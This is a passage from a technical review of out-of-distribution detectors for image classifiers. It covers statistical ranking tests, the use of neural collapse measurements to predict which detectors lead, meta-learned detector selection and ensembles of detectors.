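$$Q = 4\,(1.75^2 + 1.75^2 + 2.5^2) - 48 = 1.5.$$

If the detectors were equal, $Q$ would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For three detectors, the p-value is $e^{-Q/2}$, or about 0.47, so differences at least this large would arise by chance nearly half the time. This approximation is rough with only four settings, but counting all $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible sets of rankings gives an exact p-value of about 0.65. Both p-values are compatible with no difference between the detectors.

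Four settings are too few to detect anything but a very consistent difference, so this result doesn't show that the detectors are equal. If the same pattern of ranks continued over 16 settings, $Q$ would be 6 and the p-value about 0.05. Even then, the test would only be evidence that the three detectors aren't all equal. It wouldn't be evidence that A is better than B, since their average ranks would still be the same.

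Tajwar and colleagues' 16 dataset pairs are enough to find real differences between methods. From their counts of wins without tuning, the average ranks on the full training data are 1.6 for Mahalanobis, 2.2 for POD, 2.6 for ODIN and 3.6 for MSP, which gives $Q = 19.3$ and a p-value of about 0.0002. With a tenth of the data, ODIN has the best average rank instead of Mahalanobis, and the p-value is about 0.003. Both p-values are somewhat too small because the test treats the 16 pairs as independent, but they share only three ID datasets. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for either ranking.

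### Groups of tied leaders

A significant Friedman test shows that some detectors differ, but not which ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, November 2025, since revised) is the most thorough attempt to identify them. It compares 22 scores, half computed from the class outputs and half from the features.

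Their main comparison uses 280 VGG-13s, an older type of convolutional network, and 40 vision transformers. The VGG-13s learned from scratch, while the transformers started from pretrained weights. There are four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, and TinyImageNet. The VGG-13s come from three training methods, with five seeds for each configuration:

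- **ConfidNet** trains a classifier normally and then adds an output that learns to predict how reliable each answer is.
- **DeVries** lets the network see part of the correct answer during training, at a cost.
- **Deep Gamblers** gives the network an extra option to abstain.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups using four distances computed with CLIP. For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group is house numbers and three sets of scenes, and the far group is Places365 and Textures.

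They scored the detectors with AURC and a newer version of it, AUGRC, which averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. For OOD detection, they kept only the ID images that the classifier gets right. If a share $q$ of the remaining inputs is OOD, then

$$\text{AUGRC} \approx \frac{q^2}{2} + q(1-q)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

On a given network and OOD dataset, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors exactly as AUROC would on the same images.

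After a significant Friedman test, they compared every pair of detectors with Conover's test, which checks whether two average ranks are further apart than chance would explain. They then looked for the largest sets in which no two detectors differ significantly, and reported the set with the best average rank. Their worked example ranks six scores by how well they find a CIFAR-10 classifier's own mistakes, over 15 networks:

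| Score | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

Here $Q$ is about 46, so the scores clearly aren't all equal. GEN and the learned confidence form the leading group. MSP is left out because it is significantly worse than GEN, even though it is tied with the learned confidence. Two methods can each be tied with a third but not with each other, so the procedure has to check every pair within a group. On Tajwar and colleagues' full-data results, the procedure puts Mahalanobis and POD in the leading group and leaves out ODIN and MSP.

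If all 22 detectors were equal, testing each of the 231 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 12 false differences. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't correct for this in their main results, but they repeated the analysis with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. The corrected leading group contained the original one in all 48 OOD comparisons, but was identical to it in only 14, and its average size grew from 2.8 detectors to 5.0. The original results are therefore more reliable for the detectors they include in the leading group than for those they leave out.

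The main analysis also makes the evidence look stronger than it is by counting a network's AURC and AUGRC rankings separately, although both come from the same scores on the same images.

### Different leaders on convolutional networks and transformers

The table shows the scores that appear most often in the leading groups.

| Inputs to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID images the classifier gets wrong | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
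| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, ViM, ViM's residual alone |

CTM measures the angle between an image's features and the final-layer weights of the closest class. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images. Kernel PCA error measures how far the features are from a curved surface fitted to the training data. pNML estimates how easily the network could learn to give the image a different label.

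With VGG-13, as OOD images get further from the ID data, the leading scores depend less on the size of the logits and more on the direction of the features. This pattern is broadly the same for all three training methods, so it is unlikely to be due to just one of them. CIFAR-10 is an exception, because energy is the only leading score in the mid group.

Whether distance causes this change is less clear. Places365 and Textures make up the whole far group for three of the four ID datasets, so the methods that lead there may simply suit scenes and textures. For TinyImageNet, the far group contains only house numbers. The mid group for CIFAR includes the resized version of LSUN, which had visible resizing artefacts in its popular form.

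Some well-known methods do badly in this comparison. Mahalanobis++ beats the original Mahalanobis detector in 93% of cases on VGG-13 but is in only two of the 48 leading groups. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also combined ReAct with nine output-based scores on two types of convolutional network, and ReAct made all nine worse on average. But they capped the activations one stage earlier than the ReAct paper did, so this isn't an exact replication. ASH made almost no difference to most of the scores.

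### What neural collapse measures

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict the leaders from the trained network alone. They used measurements of neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear in a classifier's last layer late in training:

- The features of training images from the same class gather tightly around the class average.
- The class averages end up the same distance from the overall average and spread out as widely and evenly as possible.
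- The final-layer weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.

With three classes, the widest even spread puts the class averages 120 degrees apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(C-1)$. Eight numbers measure how close a network is to the full pattern, and computing them requires only the network and its training data.

These numbers could affect which detector works. If the features of an ID image are close to its class average, and that average lines up with the class weights, CTM gives the image a score close to its maximum of 1. An OOD image whose features fall between the classes gets a lower score. If the weights and averages point in different directions, CTM loses this advantage.

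The weights and averages align much more closely in the VGG-13s than in the fine-tuned transformers. On a scale where 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means no relation, the VGG-13s have mean scores of 0.03 to 0.13, depending on the ID dataset. The transformers have mean scores of 0.85 to 1.27, perhaps because they keep much of the structure they learned in pretraining. This fits the rankings, in which CTM does well on the VGG-13s but is not among the usual leaders on the transformers.

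To test the relationship more generally, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier checked whether detectors rank similarly on networks with similar measurements. They found correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 across four groups of networks: the three VGG-13 training methods and the transformers. Part of this correlation arises because the ID dataset affects both the measurements and the rankings. After they controlled for the dataset, the correlations fell to between 0.31 and 0.41 for three of the groups and disappeared for Deep Gamblers.

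### A shortlist for a new network

The predictor uses a separate logistic regression for each detector to estimate, from the eight measurements, the chance that the detector belongs to the leading group. The shortlist contains every detector with a chance of at least 50%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted these models on the VGG-13s and applied them unchanged to 56 ResNet-18s, without using any OOD data from the new networks.

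They judged a shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between its best detector and the best of all 22 detectors. The table gives the average regret, multiplied by 1,000. CTM was the best single detector to use everywhere.

| OOD group | Always CTM | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist | Reduction from CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 75% |
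| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 80% |

The reductions of 55% to 80% are large, but they overstate how useful the prediction is. The shortlists contain about eight detectors on average, and the regret counts only the best of them. A user would still have to choose among the eight without knowing which is best. Even a random shortlist beats CTM on this measure, and it accounts for more than half of the reduction in every group. The prediction does improve on random shortlists, but by a smaller margin, lowering regret by 36% for near- and mid-OOD data and by 65% for far-OOD data.

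One unit of regret in the table corresponds to at least 0.4 points of AUROC. Always using CTM therefore loses at least 1.4 points in the mid group, compared with about 0.35 for the best detector in the predicted shortlist.

The ResNet-18s were also only partly new, because they had the same ID datasets and training methods as the VGG-13s. The predictor needs each measurement relative to the average for other networks of the same architecture, so someone with a single trained network would have to get that average another way.

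The method failed on less similar networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the method's. With classifiers built on self-supervised networks, the predictor failed on far-OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measurements work well for selecting detectors only between closely related families of convolutional networks.

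Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of the combinations of ImageNet model and OOD dataset, more than any other detector. The original Mahalanobis detector was best in 6%. This is good independent support for Müller and Hein's improvement, although another detector was still better in about two thirds of the combinations.

### Choosing from past performance

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to choose a detector based on how detectors performed on similar datasets. A language model turns short descriptions of the ID dataset, the OOD dataset and each detector into lists of numbers. A second model, trained on past results, uses these numbers to predict how well each detector will do, and MetaOOD picks the detector with the highest predicted performance.

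This approach needs a description of the OOD data, which someone deploying a classifier may not have. It also uses no information about the trained network, so it would recommend the same detector for a ResNet and a transformer with the same data.

Qin and colleagues tested MetaOOD by having it choose among 11 detectors for each of 24 dataset pairs. Its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other selection rules, and all 11 differences were significant at the 5% level. But the paper doesn't correct for making 11 comparisons, and with Holm's correction, the four closest rules would no longer be significantly worse. One of these was a small language model, GPT-4o mini, which read the descriptions and recommended the detector OpenMax every time.

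Few methods beat OpenMax in these results. The table gives AUROCs from the paper's full results, averaged over its five larger OOD datasets. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 89.7 | 79.6 | 85.3 | 92.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.0 | 77.0 | 66.3 | 99.5 |
| ViM | 86.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 | 97.1 |
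| KNN | 86.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 97.9 |
| MSP | 85.6 | 75.1 | 81.6 | 87.0 |

OpenMax has the best average of all 11 detectors on every ID dataset except FashionMNIST. Mahalanobis does better than OpenMax there, and that dataset accounts for about three quarters of what a perfect selector could gain over OpenMax on these 20 pairs. Telling FashionMNIST's greyscale clothes from ordinary photographs is an unusual task, because the images differ in much more than their subject.

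The past and new data also overlap. Qin and colleagues state that no dataset in a test pair appeared during training, but Textures is on their lists of OOD datasets for both training and testing. This makes the task easier, although the test examples still differ from the training examples because Textures is paired with a different ID dataset.

### Combining detectors

A user who can't choose one detector could combine several. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent and colleagues, 2024) tests four ways to do this, using 28 detectors on OpenOOD's networks and data. The simplest is a majority vote. The second counts the ID images that every detector scores as no more unusual than the new image, and flags the new image if the count is high. The third, based on copulas, replaces the count with a fitted formula that allows for correlations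 between the detectors. The fourth matches the ID scores to points on nested spheres, so that the outer spheres correspond to more unusual combinations of scores.

There are too many possible combinations to test them all. One of their search methods, beam search, starts with the best single detectors and keeps adding others, up to a total of four. These are the AUROCs when it chose the detectors for the copula method:

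| Test | Best single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 95.8 |

The gains are large on far-OOD data and mostly small on near-OOD data. Novello and colleagues chose each combination on half of the OOD test images and scored it on the other half, so the choice was based on images from the same source as those used for scoring. They also chose separately for near and far data. On CIFAR-10, for example, the near combination is KNN with energy, while the far one is KNN with GRAM and ViM. A user has to pick one combination for both. The single detector in each row also changes with the test, which partly offsets this advantage, but there were many more combinations than single detectors to choose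 from.

With outside images in place of OOD data, several combinations still did better than the single detectors. But the search returned between 9 and 18 combinations, so the user still has to choose among them.

Combining all the detectors does not remove the need to choose among them. In the MetaOOD experiments, averaging the scores of all 11 detectors performed significantly worse than using the single detector MetaOOD selected. Novello and colleagues found that combining more than four detectors barely improved the AUROC and sometimes lowered it.

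Novello and colleagues' results also help explain GRAM's low scores in OpenOOD. They used OpenOOD's CIFAR networks and test sets but a different code library, and GRAM was their best single detector on far-OOD data for both CIFAR datasets. The implementation is therefore the most likely reason for the difference.

### Two readings of an unstable ranking

These results may mean that no general ranking of detectors exists. Qin and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true but is weak evidence here, because that average includes countless problems that nobody will ever meet. The argument that OOD detection is too broad a problem to have a single best method is more relevant, since it concerns images that people use.

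Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that the ranking of methods depends on conditions that researchers can measure. This can be true even if no method is best in general. For example, energy might be better for near-OOD images and CTM for far-OOD ones, and the ranking would then be predictable from the type of image.

The practical disagreement is over how much a user can know in advance. A user can measure a trained network's features, but can't know how far future OOD images will be from the ID data. The predicted shortlists are so long partly because each has to cover the near, mid and far groups. One advantage of measuring the network over choosing by dataset or architecture is that it could in principle detect differences between training seeds.

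So far, the evidence that detector rankings are predictable is fairly good within small convolutional networks, weak beyond them, and only correlational. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest training networks to have different degrees of neural collapse and checking whether the leading detectors change as predicted. If they don't, the measurements may mostly reflect the dataset or training method, and would be of little use for a network that differs in both.
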